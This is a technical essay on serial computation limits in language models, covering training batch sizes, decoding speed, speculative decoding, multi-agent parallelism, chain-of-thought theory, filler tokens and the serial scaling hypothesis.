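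Failures in large language models are harder to interpret. Mozer and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number from 1 to 100 and say whether it was higher or lower than each of their guesses. It answered "lower" to 60 and 41, then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The TC0 bound doesn't explain this mistake. To stay consistent, the model only had to find the lowest guess it had called too high and the highest it had called too low, and a shallow network can do that.

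Another of their examples does depend on the transformer's layout. In it, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first treated this as a river bank, then said it very likely had a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues cite Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the early layers hold a mixture of both meanings and only later layers settle on one. The early layers can't use that interpretation when they process the next words, because information in a forward pass never moves from a deeper layer to a shallower one. The model could write its interpretation down and read it back as input, but Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make without thinking.

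## Serial limits on training and running a model

A fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute in one pass. A separate limit is the clock time needed to train or run the model, even with unlimited chips.

Training updates a model's weights one batch of text at a time. For each batch, the software runs the model and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch. It then adjusts the weights. Different chips can process different texts in a batch, but each update has to wait for the one before it because the gradient depends on the current weights. Once every chip is busy, adding more shortens the run mainly by allowing larger batches and fewer updates.

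### The critical batch size

Larger batches help because the gradient from a batch is only an estimate, and averaging over more examples makes it more accurate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated the most that one update with batch size B can reduce the error:

maximum reduction / (1 + N/B).

Here N is the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradients of single examples vary compared with their average. Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per update when B is far below N, but adds almost nothing when B is far above N. The critical batch size is roughly N, where an update makes half the maximum progress.

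If the critical size is a million tokens and the run needs at least 10,000 updates however large the batches are, the formula gives the following trade-off.

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Increasing the batch size from one million to ten million tokens requires ten times as many chips to keep each update equally fast, but shortens the run by only 45%.

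McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks. It has worked less well for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly. They took saved copies of two models, with one billion and seven billion weights, from different points in training. They continued each copy with several batch sizes for two billion tokens and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. For both models, the critical size started near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and slightly better results.

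The critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training data than on model size, according to *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that model size hardly affects the number of updates needed to reach a given error. A rule published in 2024 puts the critical batch size at 17.75 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. By this rule, training on 100 times as much data allows batches about nine times as large, so the run still needs about 11 times as many updates.

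The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, treat each grid of weights as a whole. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. In one test at NVIDIA, which trained a model on three trillion tokens, increasing the batch from 25 million to 75 million tokens cut the number of updates from about 120,000 to a little over 40,000. With Muon, the average coding score stayed at about 62%, but the score on a harder test of general knowledge fell from 58.2% to 55.6%.

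These batches are less extreme than they sound because the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only 6 of its 128 sub-networks, or experts. From a batch of 75 million tokens, each expert receives about 3.5 million on average.

No single optimizer is best at every batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimizers separately at each size. SOAP did best from 128,000 to one million tokens but came third at two million. They also found that when the batch suddenly grows 16-fold, up to 59.5% of the resulting loss of quality comes from 768 of the about 85 million directions in which the weights can move, those where the error changes most steeply. This suggests that better optimizers could raise the critical batch size further.

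Reducing the number of updates shortens training only if each update stays fast. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon learned more than AdamW from the same amount of data in every test, but its calculations took 56% to 70% of the training time on a single chip. Given equal time, AdamW did better on both language models. Faster code would reduce this disadvantage, and so would larger batches, because the optimizer runs once per update regardless of batch size.

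### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, an update takes some minimum time, because the layers have to run in order and chips need time to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this minimum to estimate the largest training run that anyone could finish in three months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives a simple version of the calculation:

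1. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in a row on the way forward and two on the way back. A model with 120 layers therefore needs 480 per update.
2. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication between chips, so an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
3. Three months leave time for about 1.8 billion updates. At four million tokens each, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
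4. A common rule recommends 20 training tokens per weight, which allows a model with nearly 400 trillion weights.

Training that model would take about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, roughly 400,000 times as many as the largest known run in 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall. They expected efficiency to start falling at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because chips would spend too much time waiting for data. Adding chips can make up for that inefficiency at extra expense, but it can't push training past the latency wall.

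Current training runs are far from the serial limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, on about 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of up to 16 million. That is about a million updates, which would take little more than an hour if each ran in the minimum time. The actual run took about two months on 16,000 chips, so the amount of computation limited its speed far more than serial depth did.

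The estimate is also very sensitive to batch size, because the maximum number of operations grows with the square of the batch size. Increasing the batch from four million tokens to the 100 million that Khona and colleagues used would raise the maximum by a factor of 625, to about 10³⁴ operations. Their version of Muon would add 48 matrix multiplications in a row, but it can process all layers at once, so the serial chain would grow by only about a tenth. Nobody has shown that such large batches would work for a model with hundreds of trillions of weights.

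Doubling the training time would also quadruple the limit, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods may become obsolete. In a separate analysis of power, chips, data and latency, Epoch AI judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a hundredth of the original limit, would probably be feasible by 2030.

### Reading the weights for every token

A language model generates tokens one at a time, and each token requires a forward pass. When the model serves a single user, it spends most of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, a modern form of what Backus called the von Neumann bottleneck.

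Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts released in 2026, uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, a chip has to read 3.8 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes 1.1 milliseconds and limits the model to about 880 tokens a second. The H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second, so the 3.8 billion needed for each token take only about 4 microseconds. This leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

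The chip has to read the model's weights again for each token, because its fast internal memory holds only tens of megabytes. Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, since each weight it reads contributes to many answers, but it doesn't make any user's answer arrive sooner.

Dividing the weights among several chips speeds up the model somewhat for a single user. With eight H100s, each chip reads its eighth of the weights in 0.14 milliseconds, but the chips usually have to combine their results twice per layer, which takes about 10 microseconds each time. In a model with 30 layers this adds 0.6 milliseconds, so eight chips are only about 1.5 times as fast as one.

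### Speculative decoding

Since reading the weights takes so much longer than the arithmetic, checking several tokens in one pass costs little more than producing one. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up a large model with the help of a small one:

1. The small model writes a draft of, say, eight tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
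3. The software goes through the draft in order. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates more likely than the small model does, in proportion to the difference p − q.
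5. If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model's probabilities.

The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Suppose the next word is either "tea" or "coffee". The small model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The small model drafts "tea" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 60/80, so "tea" comes out 60% of the time. The software always keeps a drafted "coffee", which accounts for 20%, and replaces each rejected "tea" with "coffee", which adds another 20%, for a total of 40%.

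A token comes out directly with probability p or q, whichever is smaller. If p is larger, replacements supply exactly the missing p − q, because the total probability of rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls across all tokens.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that this method produces three to six tokens per pass of the large model with drafts of eight tokens. If each token is accepted independently with the same probability, that range implies a probability of roughly 70% to 90%. Lengthening the draft soon adds little. At 80%, doubling it from eight tokens to 16 raises the average yield per pass only from 4.3 tokens to 4.9.

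The gain in speed can be smaller than the gain in tokens per pass. Drafting takes time, and in a mixture-of-experts model different tokens need different weights. Gemma 4 uses 8 of 128 experts per token. If each token's experts were picked at random, nine tokens would need about 56 different experts, and the chip would have to read about 12 billion weights instead of the 3.8 billion needed for one token. The chip reads fewer weights when neighbouring tokens share experts.

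Speculative decoding works because much of a text is easy to guess. It doesn't shorten a chain of steps whose results the small model can't predict, such as the repeated hashes in the earlier example. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once instead of drafting token by token. The one in the report, which Google adapted from Gemma 4, averages about 20 tokens per pass and 1,500 tokens a second on one H100, with some loss of quality.

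### Chips for fast decoding

Some companies build chips that keep a model's weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of this memory. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second for one user on Cerebras hardware running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion weights per token. The firm measured 1,038 on eight Nvidia Blackwell chips using speculative decoding, and 549 on hardware from Groq, another maker of specialised chips.

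Reading weights no longer seems to be the main limit on the Cerebras system's speed. The company gives its memory speed as 21 petabytes a second, fast enough to read 17 gigabytes in less than a microsecond. The measured time per token was about 400 microseconds, or about 8 microseconds for each of the model's 48 layers. Most of that time probably goes to running the layers in order and moving results around, including between processors, because the model doesn't fit on one.

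### Many agents at once

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to work on a task. Several agents can divide a task, but they can't finish it in less time than its slowest chain of dependent steps takes.

In Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, a main agent can divide work among as many as 100 helper agents. To measure the time a task takes, Moonshot counts the main agent's steps and, at each stage, only those of the slowest helper. This count is the task's serial depth, measured in agent actions. Moonshot reported that helpers cut the clock time by a factor of up to 4.5 on tasks that involve collecting many facts from the web. If 100 helpers shared the parallel work equally, Amdahl's law implies that about 21% of the job was serial at that speedup. Searching for many separate facts is unusually easy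 to divide.

Software projects can be harder to divide. In February 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They worked well in parallel while there were many separate bugs to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. The researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then had an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent hit different bugs and they could work in parallel again.

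Agents also wait for their tools. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens at 100 a second and runs a two-minute test after each of 20 code changes. The writing takes 500 seconds and the tests take 2,400. A chip that generates tokens ten times faster shortens the whole job by only 16%.

Experiments can run at the same time only if researchers can plan them in advance. Dang and colleagues compared 216 rules for adjusting a language model's training to larger batches, and with enough chips they could have tested all the rules at once. But they tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping the best value before changing the next setting, so each stage of the search depended on the results of the previous one.

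Long tasks also slow down reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software updates the model's weights according to how well it did. Many attempts can run in parallel, and McCandlish and colleagues found that an agent for the video game Dota 2 could use batches of millions of game steps. But in the simplest set-up, each update can happen only after the longest attempt finishes. An attempt of 100,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes 17 minutes, which leaves time for about 7,900 updates in three months, compared with 1.8 billion at the latency wall. If each attempt includes an eight-hour experiment, fewer than 270 updates fit. Developers can shorten the wait by updating the weights before the slowest attempts finish, but those attempts then come partly from an older version of the model.

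## Written reasoning as serial computation: one long chain or many short ones

Writing an answer adds serial depth because each token has to be fed back into the first layer before the model can compute the next one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. If a result takes all 32 layers of a model to compute, no layers remain in that pass to build on it, but once the model has written the result down, the next pass can use another 32.

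A token carries little of what the model computed. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token holds at most 17 bits, while the top layer holds thousands of numbers at each position. Attention gives later passes access to more of the earlier computation, but layer 5 can read only the results of layer 4 at earlier positions, not those of layer 32.

### Tracking the cups in writing

The five-cup problem shows how writing helps. Call the cups A to E, in positions 1 to 5, and take the four swaps that served earlier as an example of combining shuffles in pairs. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap produces this:

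| Swap positions | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

The model needs only the previous line and the next shuffle to write each line, so the same few layers are enough for a list of any length. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes 1,000 tokens if one token can represent a whole arrangement. By the earlier formula, a transformer that combines the shuffles in pairs without writing anything needs 45 layers.

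Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in different ways. One version had to give the final answer directly, and another learned to write out the partial results first. A third was trained to output the same partial results, one at each position, but could not read its outputs back in. This third version controls for the fact that partial results give a model more to learn from, apart from any extra depth. Only the models that wrote and reread their partial results did the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions.

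Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the circuit value problem and in repeated squaring, the operation behind Rivest's time-lock puzzle. Written reasoning helped models with few layers the most. Their squaring task is easier than Rivest's, though, because the modulus is a prime below 1,000, so anyone can use his shortcut.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. They proved that if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve either task directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve both if it writes out the working, and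 five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

For arithmetic, the model carries out one operation per line and copies the rest of the expression. So 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 becomes 2 × 7 − 5, then 14 − 5, then 9. The copying makes the chain long, so an expression with 100 operations and no brackets takes about 10,000 tokens.

Neither task is inherently serial, as the methods of Brent and Csanky show. Writing out intermediate steps helps here because a transformer has fixed depth, and even a problem with a fast parallel solution may need more depth than the transformer has. So chain of thought can improve a model's answers even when the problem doesn't need a long serial chain.

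Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. In their main construction, a transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, each recording what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps.

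| Written steps for input length n | With n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | The five cups and any other system with a fixed number of states, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | A million, for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

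The last row includes the P-complete problems. The constructions assume a slightly modified transformer, such as one in which each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

In theory, a handful of reasoning steps adds little computational power, and Li and colleagues explain why. If the model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one that matches what the model would have written at each point, and output its answer. For T tokens, this multiplies the circuit's size by 2ᵀ, which is still polynomial if T is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The argument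 is weaker for a real model, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow about 10⁵¹ chains.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates with T written tokens. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token, using attention to fetch the gate's two inputs. For the five-gate circuit in the earlier example, it would write 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The number of tokens matches the circuit's work rather than its depth, so a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers takes a million tokens by this method. In this sense, written reasoning is a rather wasteful way to gain depth. The construction also stores the circuit's layout in the model's position codes, so it needs a different model for each input length.

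*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, adds that a chain of unlimited length lets transformers simulate any Turing machine. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, supply the missing proof that each increase in length matters. If the number of steps r is at least n, raising it to r^(1+ε) lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before, however small ε is. For example, n^1.01 steps are strictly more powerful than n.

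Le and colleagues start their proof from a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. A transformer with t steps can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t³ time, while a transformer with t⁹ steps can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t⁹ time. Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ time than in t³, so transformers can solve more with t⁹ written steps than with t. To show that even an increase from n to n^1.01 steps helps, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless stars. If n^1.01 steps solved no more problems than n, the same would hold for padded inputs, and repeating the argument would eventually show that n⁹ steps solve no more than n, contradicting the first result.

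Unlike most results in the field, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1. But it shows only that some problem, possibly an artificial one, needs the extra steps. Each extra token also adds both work and depth, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two provides the added power.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens help separate work from depth. They are meaningless, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and are placed between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at every dot, so each dot adds work. But the next token will be a dot whatever the top layer computes, so no result returns to the first layer, and the software can process all the dots in a single pass. The depth stays the same, apart from a few more rounds of addition inside attention.

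Filler should therefore help with problems that split into many independent parts. To find out whether any three of 14 numbers add up to zero, a model has to check 364 triples, and it can check different triples at different dots. Filler shouldn't help with a chain of dependent steps if the chain has more steps than the model has layers. Even with a polynomial number of dots, a fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0.

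*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) compares real reasoning steps with filler dots on one task, telling whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. It proves that the number of reasoning steps needed is proportional to the length of the string, while the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial in that length. The proof covers only transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. Transformers with ordinary attention, which averages over many positions, can do this task without a chain of either kind.

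*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that two early language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on standard benchmarks with filler than when they answered directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training examples designed for the purpose. Recent large models benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as well as K2.5, a later version of Kimi trained for reasoning, with its written reasoning switched off.

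| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

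The equations are consistent with the theory, even though each depends on the one before. A typical problem sets ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asks for 3da − 79, so the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, which is enough for a chain of four operations, but it seems to lack room to do each operation reliably.

Brauer and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside DeepSeek V3 by translating the numbers at each layer and position into the token they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Written reasoning thus seems to lengthen the computation, while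 filler only widens a single pass.

The dots also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored contents of the dots from one problem into another with a different intermediate value. On the equations, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the candidates, although the model gave that answer in only 6% of cases.

Some of the benefit may not come from extra computation on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models with 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and Fibonacci numbers. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but never to the level reached with written reasoning. The best filler varied between models and tasks. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the kinds that helped most when the prompt included ten worked examples lowered accuracy when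 it included none. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues prevented it from attending to the question, so it wasn't working on the problem there. They suggest that it may have changed how the model distributes its attention.

### One long chain against many short ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long chain of thought or for many short ones, with a vote on the answer. For example, 32,000 tokens could make one chain or 16 chains of 2,000. At 100 tokens a second, the long chain takes over five minutes, while the short ones take 20 seconds if they run together. The short chains also take less computation, because each token attends only to the earlier tokens in its own chain. That comes to about 512 million pairs of tokens for the long chain and 32 million for all the short ones. Running the short chains together also reduces memory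 reads, because the chip can use each weight it reads for all 16.

But the long chain has 16 times the depth. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (*Let Me Think!*, 2025) asked how many short chains it takes to make up for that. In their task, a model gets a list of links between points, in random order, and must identify which of two end points is connected to a given starting point. They first proved that a chain of polynomial length can solve the task. They also proved that a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does hardly better than a coin toss, assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. The second proof is short because a constant-length chain stays in TC0 and the majority vote adds only one more gate of a kind that TC0 allows.

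Real chains of thought are much longer than that, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point in a network. The network is a row of d junctions, with two paths between each junction and the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. Nothing at a junction shows which path is shorter, and an explorer who picks at random takes 1.5l steps per junction on average. A chain almost always reaches the end if it has somewhat more than 2ld steps, but rarely does if it has somewhat less than 1.5ld.

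With 40 junctions, a budget of 1.25ld steps is enough only if the explorer picks the short path at least 30 times, which has a probability of about one in 900. With 80 junctions and the same budget per junction, the probability falls to about one in 230,000. An explorer who runs out of steps has to guess, so almost all the votes are random, and the number of chains needed for a reliable majority grows exponentially with d. This is the exponential gap of the paper's title. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove it for their simplified explorer, and they acknowledge that no theorem yet connects real transformers to that model.

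Their experiments fit it well, however. They trained four-layer transformers on networks with five junctions, where dead ends and paths leading back add to the possible wrong turns. A model trained on shortest routes found a valid route in 0.0% of cases, where the predicted chance was one in 768. A model trained on full searches, including the wrong turns, always succeeded. For any total number of tokens, one long chain from this model beat several shorter ones. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing on a small network of this kind, and voting helped only beyond that point.

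Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained a model on its own successful attempts at a three-junction task. After four rounds, the share of its routes that were valid rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer than any in its original training data.

Checking whether two points are connected has a fast parallel solution, as the earlier result on transformers with a logarithmic number of layers shows. The gap between one long chain and many short ones therefore does not prove that the task needs serial computation. The short chains fail because none can use another's intermediate results, which makes sixteen of them a very weak kind of parallel computer.

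### Controlling how long a model thinks

Reasoning models offer a more practical test, since developers can vary the length of their chains. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, a 32-billion-weight model trained on only 1,000 worked solutions. Their software shortens the model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends the thinking phase. It lengthens the reasoning by removing that marker when the model produces it and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, lengthening the reasoning raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, which is two more of the 30 problems. Adding "Wait" more than about six times brought no further gain.

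Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University trained a model to control the length of its reasoning. The model, L1, was released in March 2025 and has 1.5 billion weights. Each training prompt specifies a number of tokens, and the reward is higher for a correct answer and lower the further the chain is from that length. At the same length, L1 scored up to 20 percentage points higher on mathematics than a model controlled by s1's method, probably because L1 had learned to finish within its budget while the other model was cut off before it finished reasoning. L1's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the chain's length, so each doubling added a similar number of points.

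Liu and colleagues cite both results as practical support for the idea that models need more serial computation. Neither result isolates the effect of depth, because longer chains also use more total computation. Muennighoff and colleagues did compare s1 with a vote over up to 64 answers, and s1 scored higher. But those answers came from the model that s1 was trained from, which had not yet been trained in long reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of depth with that of training.

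Later studies disagree about the value of longer chains. Guojun Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the apparent benefit of length in such tests comes from cutting chains short, which hurts performance, and that adding "Wait" can make a model waver between answers. Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues found the same year that accuracy rose and then fell as they extended the chains, and that spending the tokens on parallel chains gave up to 20% higher accuracy. By contrast, Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra found, across five open models and three benchmarks, that building each attempt on the one before beat voting among independent attempts in about 96% of comparisons at equal token budgets. Part of the disagreement is about what "longer" means. A model that reads "Wait" after finishing may have nothing left to do, while one that revises a previous attempt has something to work on.

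### When longer chains do worse

Written reasoning hardly helps on many questions. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* analysed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was almost the same with and without written reasoning unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. The models are no longer current, but the finding makes sense if most knowledge questions need little serial depth.

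Longer chains can also be less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several chains that the same model wrote for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, while the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate.

This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. A model that has gone wrong often keeps searching, which makes its chain longer. Comparing chains for the same question also can't show that harder questions need longer chains. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) likewise finds that accuracy falls when chains become needlessly long, but that right and wrong answers overlap so much in length that length alone is a poor guide to quality.

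Better evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse comes from tasks designed to have that effect. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has, with irrelevant numbers added. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use the irrelevant numbers.

Errors are also more likely in longer chains, which the theorems don't account for. If a model tracks five cups and gets each shuffle right 99.9% of the time, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 shuffles without a mistake, though it can still reach the right answer if it notices and corrects its mistakes.

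### Voting and verification

Voting corrects slips of this kind well, as long as each chain is long enough to work through every shuffle. If ten models, or ten runs of one model, each track the cups through 1,000 shuffles, about four will end with the correct arrangement. The other six will probably be scattered over the 119 wrong arrangements, so the correct one gets the most votes.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced this kind of voting for language models in 2022. With 40 chains per question, it raised PaLM's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works as long as the model's most common answer is the correct one. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a vote over five independent chains is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 chains about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, adding more chains makes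 the vote less accurate.

A verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, removes this condition because one correct chain is then enough. If each chain has a 1% chance of success, 100 chains have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 500 have a 99% chance. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for checking repairs. An open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On problems without automatic tests, they found that voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though further samples kept producing correct answers.

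The better way to use tokens depends mainly on how likely a short chain is to succeed. On Mirtaheri and colleagues' networks, that chance falls exponentially as the problem grows, and lengthening the chain is the only practical option. Once a chain is long enough to have a reasonable chance of reaching the answer, extra length helps less and less, and they conclude that it is then better to add chains. A tight deadline also favours many chains, as does a reliable verifier, which makes even a small chance of success useful. In mathematics, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the best method depended on the problem's difficulty. On easy problems, a model did best by repeatedly revising a single answer, because its first attempt was usually close. On harder ones, it did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, because revising an attempt that starts from the wrong idea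 seldom fixes it.

### Models trained to branch and merge

Independent chains duplicate work and can't use each other's results. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to control when their reasoning splits into parallel branches and when the branches merge.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues (2025) gave a model two commands, one that starts several child threads with separate instructions and one that returns their results to the parent. They tested it on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With room for 4,000 tokens in each thread, the model solved 83.4% of the games, compared with 60.0% for a model that searched in a single chain. When both models could use about 20,000 tokens in total, the scores were closer, at 80.1% and 66.6%. Threads help partly because each has its own memory, so the parent reads a short result instead of the whole search.

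ParaThinker, a system from September 2025, has a model write several lines of reasoning on the same problem, then read them all before answering. With eight lines, accuracy on mathematics rose by an average of 12.3% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 7.5% for one with seven billion, while answers took only about 7% longer. Its developers argue that a single chain suffers from "tunnel vision", because a poor first step commits the model to a bad approach. In such cases, merging the lines should work better than voting on their answers, because the model can combine a correct idea from one line with a correct calculation from another.

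Other systems are designed to be faster at the same accuracy. ThreadWeaver, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere described in late 2025, trains an eight-billion-weight model to open parallel threads within its reasoning. On mathematics, it was about as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought, and the longest path through its threads was at best about two-thirds as long as that chain. Kimi K2.5 had a much larger speedup on web searches, up to 4.5 times. Competition mathematics seems to contain long stretches that the model can't divide, or at least hasn't learned to.

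Large commercial systems also use parallel thinking. Google DeepMind said that a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions at once before combining them, scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The company didn't publish a comparison with a single chain of the same total length, so outsiders can't tell how much the parallel thinking contributed to the score.

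## The serial scaling hypothesis and the objections to it

Liu and colleagues published *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* in July 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They hypothesise that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling dynamic systems, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient", and progress requires more serial computation.

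"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between serial and parallel problems. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Researchers usually report the computation behind a model as a single number, which hides this difference.

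### The definition

Liu and colleagues count a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions. The five-cup problem doesn't qualify, although probably no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it.

The definition also covers problems far harder than any in P, but Liu and colleagues concede that the main obstacle to solving these is the exponential amount of work, and that their hypothesis applies best to problems in P itself. Sudoku on boards of any size is NP-complete, so it probably lies outside P and only loosely illustrates the hypothesis.

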